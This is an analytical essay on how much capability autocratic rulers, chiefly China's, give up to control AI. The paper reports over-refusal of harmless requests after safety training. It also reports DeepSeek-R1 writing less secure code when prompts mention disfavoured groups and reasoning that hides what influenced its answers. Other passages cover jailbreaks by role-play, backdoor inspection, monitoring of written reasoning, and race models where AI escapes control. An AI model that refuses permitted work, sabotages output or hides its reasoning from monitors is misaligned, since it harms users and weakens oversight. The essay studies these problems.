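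These averages also leave out harmless requests that a model refuses. After training, one of Sun and colleagues' smaller models refused 22 percent of harmless requests designed to look harmful, up from about 5 percent. When it was trained without countermeasures, it refused 48 percent. In Fu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B's refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 0.5 to 11 percent. Such refusals are mostly an annoyance in a chatbot, but a ruler could lose a war if his air defences made similar mistakes.

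Developers can also begin safety training before a model has learned to be an assistant. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety Mid-Training* by mixing safety material with general reasoning exercises. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen3-8B fell from 25 to 5 percent, while its general score rose from 70 to 77. The smallest Qwen model's general score almost doubled. Much of this gain must have come from the general exercises, since the comparison was with raw models that had never practised answering questions. The models also stayed largely safe after further training on purely general material, which is more useful to a ruler because a ministry could adapt such a model to its own work with less risk of accidentally removing the safeguards.

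*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The newer results support this, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that its method had only a marginal effect on general ability. But when a safeguard barely reduces ability, we can infer little from a ruler's use of it about what he would sacrifice for control.

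### Readable reasoning

Another way to monitor a model is to have a person or a second model read its written reasoning for signs that it is planning to cheat or disobey. Writing out the reasoning takes extra computing because the model has to compute each piece of text in turn. A model might reach the same answer with less computing if it could use private shorthand or do more of the work in internal calculations that never become words.

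Suppose a model needs 3,000 words of plain reasoning to solve a problem that it could solve with 2,000 words of shorthand. By Leike's measure, the tax is 50 percent. If a second model reads all 3,000 words at a tenth of the cost of writing them, the tax rises to 65 percent. But writing things out also helps models solve problems, so only the words that developers wouldn't pay for anyway count as a tax.

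Developers may give up more capability in the designs they never try. If models that reason without words turned out to be much more capable, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would have to forgo them, and it couldn't measure that loss without building one. Readable reasoning also doesn't necessarily show what influenced a model's answer. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) mentions research by Anthropic in which DeepSeek-R1 more often than not failed to disclose what had influenced its answers.

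### The price of political obedience

Chinese law requires AI services to keep to approved political positions, and Huawei has published an estimate of how much performance models lose by doing so. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained on about 1,000 Ascend chips. According to a Reuters report by Eduardo Baptista, Huawei put the loss of performance at less than 1 percent. The model blocked nearly 100 percent of common harmful content, including politically sensitive material, but the success rate fell to 40 percent when users disguised their requests through role-play or coded language. Huawei gave the model an overall security score of 83 percent, which it said was 8 to 15 percent better than the original DeepSeek-R1 and a rival model from Alibaba.

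If these figures are right, a government can impose simple content control with almost no loss of capability. But the figures are Huawei's own. The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* lists the tests behind the 1 percent as MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval. These tests use exam questions and short mathematics problems, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at a long programming job. Sun and colleagues may be describing the same project, since the university, the original model and the number of chips all match. They report a slightly larger loss on MMLU, about 1.5 percent.

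The original DeepSeek-R1 already had political controls. Jackson cites an American report that DeepSeek suppressed more than 85 percent of responses on subjects such as human rights, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Huawei therefore measured the loss in ability from adding more control to a model that already had some. Any ability R1 lost when DeepSeek first trained it to avoid these subjects wouldn't appear in the comparison.

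The weakness against disguised requests matters if the government wants to stop determined people. If each disguised attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of getting through, somebody who tries three times has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A government might accept this because it can punish people who try and most users never will. The same weakness would be much less acceptable in a system that controlled weapons.

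CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported signs of a less visible cost in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added details that shouldn't have affected the code, such as who the customer was or where it was based. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human checker on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

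When the prompt had no added details, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code had serious vulnerabilities. Lawfare reports 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure for DeepSeek-R1 rose to 27.2 percent. References to Uyghurs or to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In one follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for Uyghurs that let anybody open the administrator's page. The website it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

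DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time. The researchers ran the model without any outside filter and could read its reasoning, which sometimes contained a detailed plan for the whole program even though the model then refused to write it.

CrowdStrike couldn't establish why the code got worse. It doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its behaviour in unrelated work. Chance could explain part of the result, because each combination had only 250 answers and anyone who tests 121 combinations will find a few unusual ones. The Tibet figure amounts to 68 flawed answers, about 20 more than expected at the normal rate. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because several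 of the bad combinations involved subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, content control does damage that ordinary tests don't detect. A Chinese leader presumably doesn't mind if Falun Gong gets bad software, but his own engineers run industrial systems in Tibet and could get bad software too. He could conclude from Huawei's tests that control barely reduced performance and never learn about the damage, much as Saddam apparently didn't see how much his restrictions on training had weakened his army.

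### What censorship does to training data

Controlling people can also make AI worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A censorship system learns from examples of forbidden posts, but people in a repressive country are afraid to write them, so the system has fewer examples and performs worse.

Yang tested this on Chinese data, starting with 10 million posts from the social network Weibo, scored by a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). The AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship and repression increased, according to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* Accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people say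 what they really think. Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

More data may not make up for self-censorship. Suppose 1 percent of 10 million posts would criticise the government if people felt free to write them, giving the AI 100,000 examples. If 99 percent of the critics keep quiet, it has only 1,000, probably the mildest or most heavily coded. Ten times as many posts would give it 10,000 examples, but still hardly any of the blunt ones that would appear in a crisis. Foreign posts contain blunt language, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that political discussion on Western platforms often differs sharply in style from discussion inside China.

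Yang's experiment doesn't measure the safety tax, because the ruler is controlling his people, not the AI. The harm should also be greatest in systems that judge political opinion, since a system that tracks missiles doesn't learn from Weibo. But the problem could extend to general chatbots that work in Chinese. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that China's government-backed online encyclopedia has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. However, newer language models can follow a written description of what to censor, so they may need fewer examples than the system Yang tested.

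State control can also help an AI industry. *AI-tocracy*, by the economist David Yang, Martin Beraja and other co-authors, examined Chinese facial recognition companies and their government contracts. It found that local unrest led governments to buy more AI for public security, which reduced later unrest. This demand from the state also increased innovation in facial recognition, which benefited the companies.

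The two findings are compatible because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. A frightened citizen may stop posting criticism, but a street camera still gets a usable picture of him. A ruler who seeks control could therefore end up with weaker AI for analysing what people write but stronger AI for recognising them. We don't know whether China's AI industry gained overall, since the same engineers and money might have produced something better on other projects.

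### What the gap between Chinese and American models can tell us

Chinese models are not far behind the best closed models, which is some evidence that political control does not seriously damage AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long models that anyone can download took to match earlier scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of the best downloadable models since January at four months.

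The size of the gap depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones may be a better guide.

Three months is not a reliable upper limit on how far political control sets Chinese developers back, because other things also affect the gap. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator She Zongming, says that Chinese developers are at a disadvantage in both computing power and money. These shortages could explain the whole gap even if political control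 had no effect.

American agencies and companies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the answers of American ones. If the accusation is true, this copying can make up for some of what the developers lose in other ways. One critic disputes that Chinese progress depends on this, and points out that Moonshot released a better model after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. That is some evidence that progress doesn't depend entirely on copying, but it doesn't show how much copying helped.

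A developer would be three months behind American developers if a chip shortage set it back five months, political control set it back one, and copying recovered three. It would also be three months behind if the chip shortage set it back five months, control set it back four, and copying recovered six. So the gap isn't even a reliable upper limit on the setback from control. Safety training also sets American developers back, so the comparison could at best show the difference between that setback and the one from political control.

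An AI model can lag behind the best ones for reasons that have little to do with politics. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an American model that isn't subject to Chinese content rules, 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The unmeasured price of assurance

A ruler who fears betrayal needs more than an AI that behaves well on average, because one successful betrayal could remove him. Fu and colleagues tested their safer version of Qwen3-8B on 159 kinds of harmful behaviour, using many disguised requests that people had written to get around safeguards. Only 0.7 percent of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 62 percent of the behaviours.

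A ruler would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system would betray him in fewer than 1 in 100,000 situations. If each trial were an hour-long simulated crisis, running them one after another would take about 34 years, though engineers could run many at once. The trials still wouldn't be enough if the system could distinguish a simulation from a real crisis.

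A ruler who couldn't rely on tests might require a human officer to approve every action. If the AI can make 1,000 decisions an hour and the officer can check 120, the ruler gives up 88 percent of the AI's speed. If a better system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and the officer works no faster, he gives up almost 99 percent. The share of speed lost to this kind of control therefore rises as AI improves, even if training a model to refuse harmful requests gets cheaper.

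Other methods, such as having several systems check one another or stopping the AI only when it does something unusual, might sacrifice much less capability. To measure the loss, engineers would have to set a required level of assurance, then compare the strongest system that met it with the strongest they could build without that requirement. None of the studies above makes this comparison for highly capable AI, and researchers would first need a trustworthy way to tell whether a system had met the requirement.

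## What autocratic governments have given up to control AI

Laboratory studies can measure how much capability AI loses to control, but not whether a ruler would accept that loss. The evidence for that has to come from what governments have done. China is the most useful case because its developers are closer to the frontier than those of any other autocracy. Its government has imposed detailed controls on what public chatbots say, but has done much less, at least openly, to ensure that people can direct and stop powerful AI.

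### What a public chatbot has to pass

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party's internet regulator. According to *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, the company hands over its rules for vetting data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff reportedly also test the model.

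*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, contains the detailed tests. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical or financial answers, so the standard covers more than censorship.

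| Stage | What the developer must do | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Sample each source before and after collecting from it | Reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtering data | Filter everything, then check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand and 10% of the data with software | At least 96% acceptable by hand and 98% by software |
| Testing answers | Ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
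| Testing refusals | Ask at least 300 questions the model should refuse and 300 it should answer | Refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second |
| After release | Watch what users type, suspend persistent offenders, update keywords weekly and repeat the assessment after important updates | No fixed rate |

The rule on data sources may reduce capability the most, because it applies to whole sources. If 6 percent of the pages on a foreign website contain banned material, the developer can't use the other 94 percent either. The size of the loss depends on which sources developers would otherwise use, which they don't publish. The standard is much vaguer about foreign data in general. It calls for developers to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably" but sets no ratio.

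The refusal test limits how much capability a chatbot can lose. A chatbot could avoid giving forbidden answers by refusing to discuss politics, so the test includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes that it must answer. The government wants chatbots to give approved answers and remain useful. Some of the small models in the laboratory studies refused too many harmless requests to pass this test, although the researchers had deliberately chosen harmless requests that looked harmful.

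The required 90 percent is also fairly lenient, since a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) suggests that officials might tolerate this because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, whereas a forbidden post on social media can reach millions.

The rules change what users see. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes research that found Chinese chatbots refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately more often than foreign ones.

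Autocratic governments have also delayed some products. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 in which an employee of a Hangzhou company described an audit by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials tested the company's model at its office. The model failed for reasons the company didn't fully understand, so staff asked other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. Leike calls this kind of delay a time-to-deployment tax. It could be substantial, because AI models improve every few months.

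But that was one company, when the system was new. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, though the final rules came out only in July of that year. Colville and colleagues report that approvals rose 34 percent from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. These figures don't show how long each company waited, but the process didn't stop the industry from growing.

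Developers including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the standard, and they are unlikely to have favoured test thresholds that would cripple their own models. The American researchers who published the standard's English translation doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

### Looser rules for a country that was behind

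Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. From 2017 to early 2020, the leaders wanted to catch up with the United States and regulated AI very little. In the crackdown that followed, the government halted the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

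By then Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party thought China had caught up in important areas of AI. According to Singer and Sheehan, they believed strict rules wouldn't hold the technology back much. So the crackdown isn't good evidence that China's leaders knowingly gave up capability, although it may have been the most expensive thing China has done to control its technology industry. Many of the crackdown's targets, such as monopolies and private tutoring companies, also had little to do with AI.

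When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became obvious that China was behind in AI. The CAC still responded strictly at first. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and all their models' answers were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, adopted many of their suggestions. The government's economic planners gained influence over AI policy, and plans for a comprehensive AI law were delayed.

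The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the new rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in party circles. She is also listed as a drafter of the 2025 standard.

This is the best evidence so far that rivalry makes an autocracy accept less control over AI, but the government kept its ban on forbidden content and gave up mainly a demand that nobody could have met. It was also facing an economic crisis. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, so officials might have loosened the rules even if American companies had been no further ahead. Protests against pandemic lockdowns had also broken out in late 2022. Domestic threats seem to make Chinese leaders favour loyal generals, but this unrest apparently made them more anxious to revive the economy, which gave them a reason to loosen the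 rules.

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence, and the government tightened some controls. It adopted rules for labelling AI-generated content. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened its potential investors and told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and some employees reportedly handed over their passports. These last measures were meant to keep people and secrets from leaving. They may make it harder for DeepSeek to raise money, but they don't make its models more obedient or less capable.

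The government was also urging everyone to use AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for AI applications to reach 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The economy was still weak and the technology seemed strong, so Singer and Sheehan couldn't say which way policy would go next. Their pattern rests on only a few changes of direction, so it would be risky to assume it will always hold.

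### Official fear of losing control

Until late 2022, "AI safety" in Chinese policy mostly meant content control, and the tests still reflect this. None of the standard's 31 risks is about an AI system escaping or resisting human control. Colville and colleagues looked at a set of sample questions that seems to come from the committee behind the standard. Only one question mentioned biological weapons, and it was about how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them.

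The standard does contain one requirement that would matter to a ruler who feared betrayal. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal can set off, and deal with any they find. But the standard sets no pass rate for this. Assessors check that the company has a method of detecting backdoors and records of using it, so a company could pass even if it searched badly. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also included a security assessment of the hardware and software that models depend on. That seems to reflect fear of foreign suppliers more than fear of AI itself.

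Chinese policy began to address loss of control more directly in 2024. That July, the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul. A government-backed AI safety association followed a few weeks later. Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and officials began developing technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses.

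None of this requires a company to hold back a model for being too capable. Monitoring and emergency plans take money and staff time, but they don't limit the system unless somebody acts on a warning.

Official language had become much stronger by the autumn of 2026. In a September essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen runs the country's main intelligence agency, so this is unusually direct evidence that people near the top of an autocracy see AI as a danger to their rule. He may not have had disloyal AI in mind, though. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

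In November, the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some people may read this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article didn't call for slower development.

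Chinese officials have rejected slower development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, proposed that AI companies slow down, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Xi visited Washington later that month and said that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither agreed to slow anything down. In December, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back.

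But Amodei's plan was a poor test of how much China would give up for control, because it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Even a Chinese leader terrified of losing control of AI would have had good reason to reject it. Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times called the whole American debate an attempt to contain China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

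The freedom China gives its AI companies is more informative. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a project that a government worried about an intelligence explosion might be expected to stop. None of these accounts describes a rule about loss of control delaying or weakening a Chinese system. The government may have intervened in secret, or its leaders may think the danger is years away. They may also fear AI but fear falling behind more. American leaders have made much the same choice, so autocracy may explain little of it.

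### The calibration dilemma

Autocrats also have to decide how much to trust the AI that watches their people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jason Lian, calls the trade-off between punishing loyal citizens and missing opponents the "calibration dilemma". Anastasopoulos said in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* that "there's no perfect setting".

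In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten or miss one, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in every thousand people it flags is a threat.

A little arithmetic shows why the best setting might keep changing. Let M be the harm to the ruler from missing an opponent and F the harm from punishing a loyal citizen. He does best by acting against anyone whose probability of being an opponent is above

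F / (F + M)

If missing an opponent is 99 times as harmful to an autocrat as a wrongful arrest, he should act whenever the probability that someone is an opponent is above 1 percent. Before a politically sensitive anniversary, the harm from missing an opponent might double, and the threshold would fall to about 0.5 percent. If wrongful arrests later led to protests, the harm from a wrongful arrest might triple. With the harm from missing an opponent back to normal, the threshold would then rise to about 3 percent. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash".

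The main example is China's pandemic health code system, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status on a phone. A red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against the lockdowns spread across the country that November, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions.

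The government swung from one policy to another, but this is weak evidence that software errors caused the change. The Henan officials misused the system on purpose, and the government had economic reasons to end the lockdowns anyway.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma, because opponents are rare, people learn to avoid detection and officials distort the data. Some trade-off will probably always remain, but in their example a system that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people. The dilemma therefore gives a ruler a strong reason to want more capable AI.

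He could also have a person check every alert, which would prevent some mistakes but create a backlog. If one officer can investigate 20 alerts a day, 10,000 alerts would take 500 days of work.

Autocrats don't seem to have cut back on surveillance because of these problems. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. The cameras didn't prevent the huge uprising of January 2026, which the regime survived by killing people on a vast scale. Russia used facial recognition in the Moscow metro to identify a man who had protested alone in 2019. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital surveillance has spread, though it accepts that there might have been more incidents without the surveillance.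 It also points out that governments that could never have built China's system can now buy parts of it.

### Human command of military AI

A ruler who feared that AI might turn on him would have most reason to restrict the systems that control weapons. By Lim's count, articles in China's army newspaper increasingly insist that human commanders must have the final say. After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

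How much capability China would give up under the agreement depends on what "involved" means. If an officer has to approve every shot, the system loses most of its speed advantage, but it loses very little if he only chooses the area and type of target and the machine does the rest. China could honour the agreement either way, so we can't yet count it as a sacrifice of capability.

It is also unclear whether Xi's distrust of his officers speeds up the army's use of AI or slows it down. Lim suspects it speeds adoption, but the same distrust could make Xi reluctant to give a general drones that would never refuse an order. If distrust speeds adoption, AI should spread fastest in jobs where officers have the most discretion, such as planning operations. If it slows adoption, AI should spread mainly in supply, maintenance and other work that is of little use in a coup. We can't tell which is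 happening from articles about the principle of human command, and the army's purchases would be better evidence.

### Rules for the state's own systems

China's published rules for chatbots mainly cover services offered to the public. The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", which leaves out a system that a ministry or an army unit builds for its own use. Where companies offer services for critical infrastructure, public security or automatic control, the State Administration for Market Regulation asks for protection "appropriate to the level of risk" but sets no separate pass rate. The requirements are therefore most exact about what chatbots may say on topics such as Taiwan, and much looser for systems that could do far more damage.

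The Chinese state has meanwhile adopted AI quickly. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to use DeepSeek's models in 2025. Colville and colleagues report that DeepSeek became the government's standard model for public services, and that its answers then moved closer to official positions. Baidu uses AI to help monitor public opinion for the military.

The government has a practical reason to exempt that kind of work. An analyst tracking a protest needs a system that can read and explain forbidden posts, and a model trained to avoid the subject would be of little use. The government may also have secret rules for its own systems that are stricter than the public ones, as many governments do for weapons and intelligence.

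Published rules on AI follow nearly the opposite pattern from coup-proofing. Saddam Hussein and Ngo Dinh Diem placed their tightest restrictions on the people who commanded troops, because those people could overthrow them. China's most detailed AI rules apply to products for ordinary citizens, who mostly use them for work and study. These rules therefore look more like an extension of press censorship than a defence against AI that might disobey the government.

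## Models of AI races and the effect of rivalry on safety

China softened its draft chatbot rules after ChatGPT showed that China was behind, but its economy was also in trouble, so we can't separate out the effect of rivalry in this case. Models of technology races can isolate that effect, though only for hypothetical players. In most of these models, an AI disaster harms everyone, whereas a ruler may care mainly about what happens to him.

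### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

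A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The other team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for letting the leader win, so it would race. If the leader chooses 0.5 instead, its score is 0.4, and the other team has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth no more than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by losing, so it has no reason to try. The leader therefore settles at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

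When both teams know the gap in capability between them, the leader's safety level is that gap divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, lowering enmity to 0.3 would make the leader completely safe, while raising it to 1 would increase the chance of disaster to 70 percent. Halving the gap would halve the leader's safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when capabilities are random, between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.

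| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. An exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large, because the winner among many teams is then probably capable enough to win without taking risks.

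The danger is lowest when teams know nothing, but knowing about rivals can lower or raise it. At the lower enmity, this knowledge reduces the danger from 56 to 42 percent. With two bitter rivals and a µ of 2, it increases the danger from 33 to 42 percent, because teams that can see they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut back on safety.

### Races between states

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states and allow for luck. They use a measure of decisiveness, m, and if one state's performance is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

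1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, but more than 99 percent of the time if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety can then determine who wins. Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer unless it is highly decisive.

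Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing how far a rival has progressed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An autocrat could make the same mistake about AI and loosen his controls needlessly, especially if he had picked his advisers for loyalty.

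They also consider regime type, but they assume that autocracies mind a disaster less, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. On this assumption, races involving autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy also cuts its own safety when its rival is an autocracy. The assumption may be right about accidents that kill ordinary citizens. But a ruler who coup-proofs his army is worried about a disaster that happens to him, and he could mind that much more than an elected leader would.

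### When rivals hold back

Newer models leave more room for restraint, though the two most relevant ones distinguish the players by capability rather than regime. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends largely on how the harm from losing control compares with the advantage of winning.

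| Name of the outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because catastrophe would cost too much |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together, but each races if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because they fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe |

The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

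*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can't both keep racing in equilibrium, and a leader that has gone far enough stops to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

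In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Autocracies are generally good at keeping secrets, so this probably matters more between states than between firms. Impatience also favours racing, since a ruler who doubts he will be in power in five years has less reason to worry about a disaster in ten.

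### A ruler who could lose even if his state wins

In these models, a disaster hurts the loser of the race as well as the winner. But a ruler whose state wins could still lose power, and perhaps his life, if his own AI turned on him or helped someone else overthrow him. The closest model to this situation is probably *To regulate or not* (2019), in which players who skip safety measures move faster but risk a personal setback that wipes out their gains.

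Winning the race might even increase this danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a successful American superintelligence project would threaten American democracy by concentrating power in a few hands. An autocrat could face a similar threat from the officials who ran his project.

We can add a race to the earlier survival condition, in which a ruler must survive both his own side and outsiders. Suppose outsiders can remove him only if he loses the race, though he may survive a loss. To use invented numbers, suppose also that if he is careful, he has a 90 percent chance of keeping his AI under control and a 40 percent chance of winning the race. Hurrying raises his chance of winning to 70 percent but lowers his chance of keeping control to 60 percent.

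| Chance of keeping power after losing the race | Survival if careful | Survival if he hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 59% |
| 50% | 63% | 51% |
| 17% | 45% | 45% |
| 0% | 36% | 42% |

He does better by being careful unless a lost race would leave him with less than about a 17 percent chance of keeping power.

Suppose an elected leader in the rival state faces the same choice, but would still have a 70 percent chance of keeping office if an AI system escaped her control, because her country's courts, army and parliament would go on working. She does better by hurrying unless she has at least a 72 percent chance of keeping office after losing the race. If both leaders had a 50 percent chance of staying in power after losing, the autocrat would be careful and she would hurry.

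An autocrat's extra caution disappears when defeat would almost certainly kill him. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states will rationally dismantle their safeguards if they see coming second as infinitely bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. But if a ruler would die from either defeat or loss of control, neither is infinitely worse than the other. He has to work out which is more likely to kill him, and that depends on how much safety he must give up for each improvement in his chance of winning.

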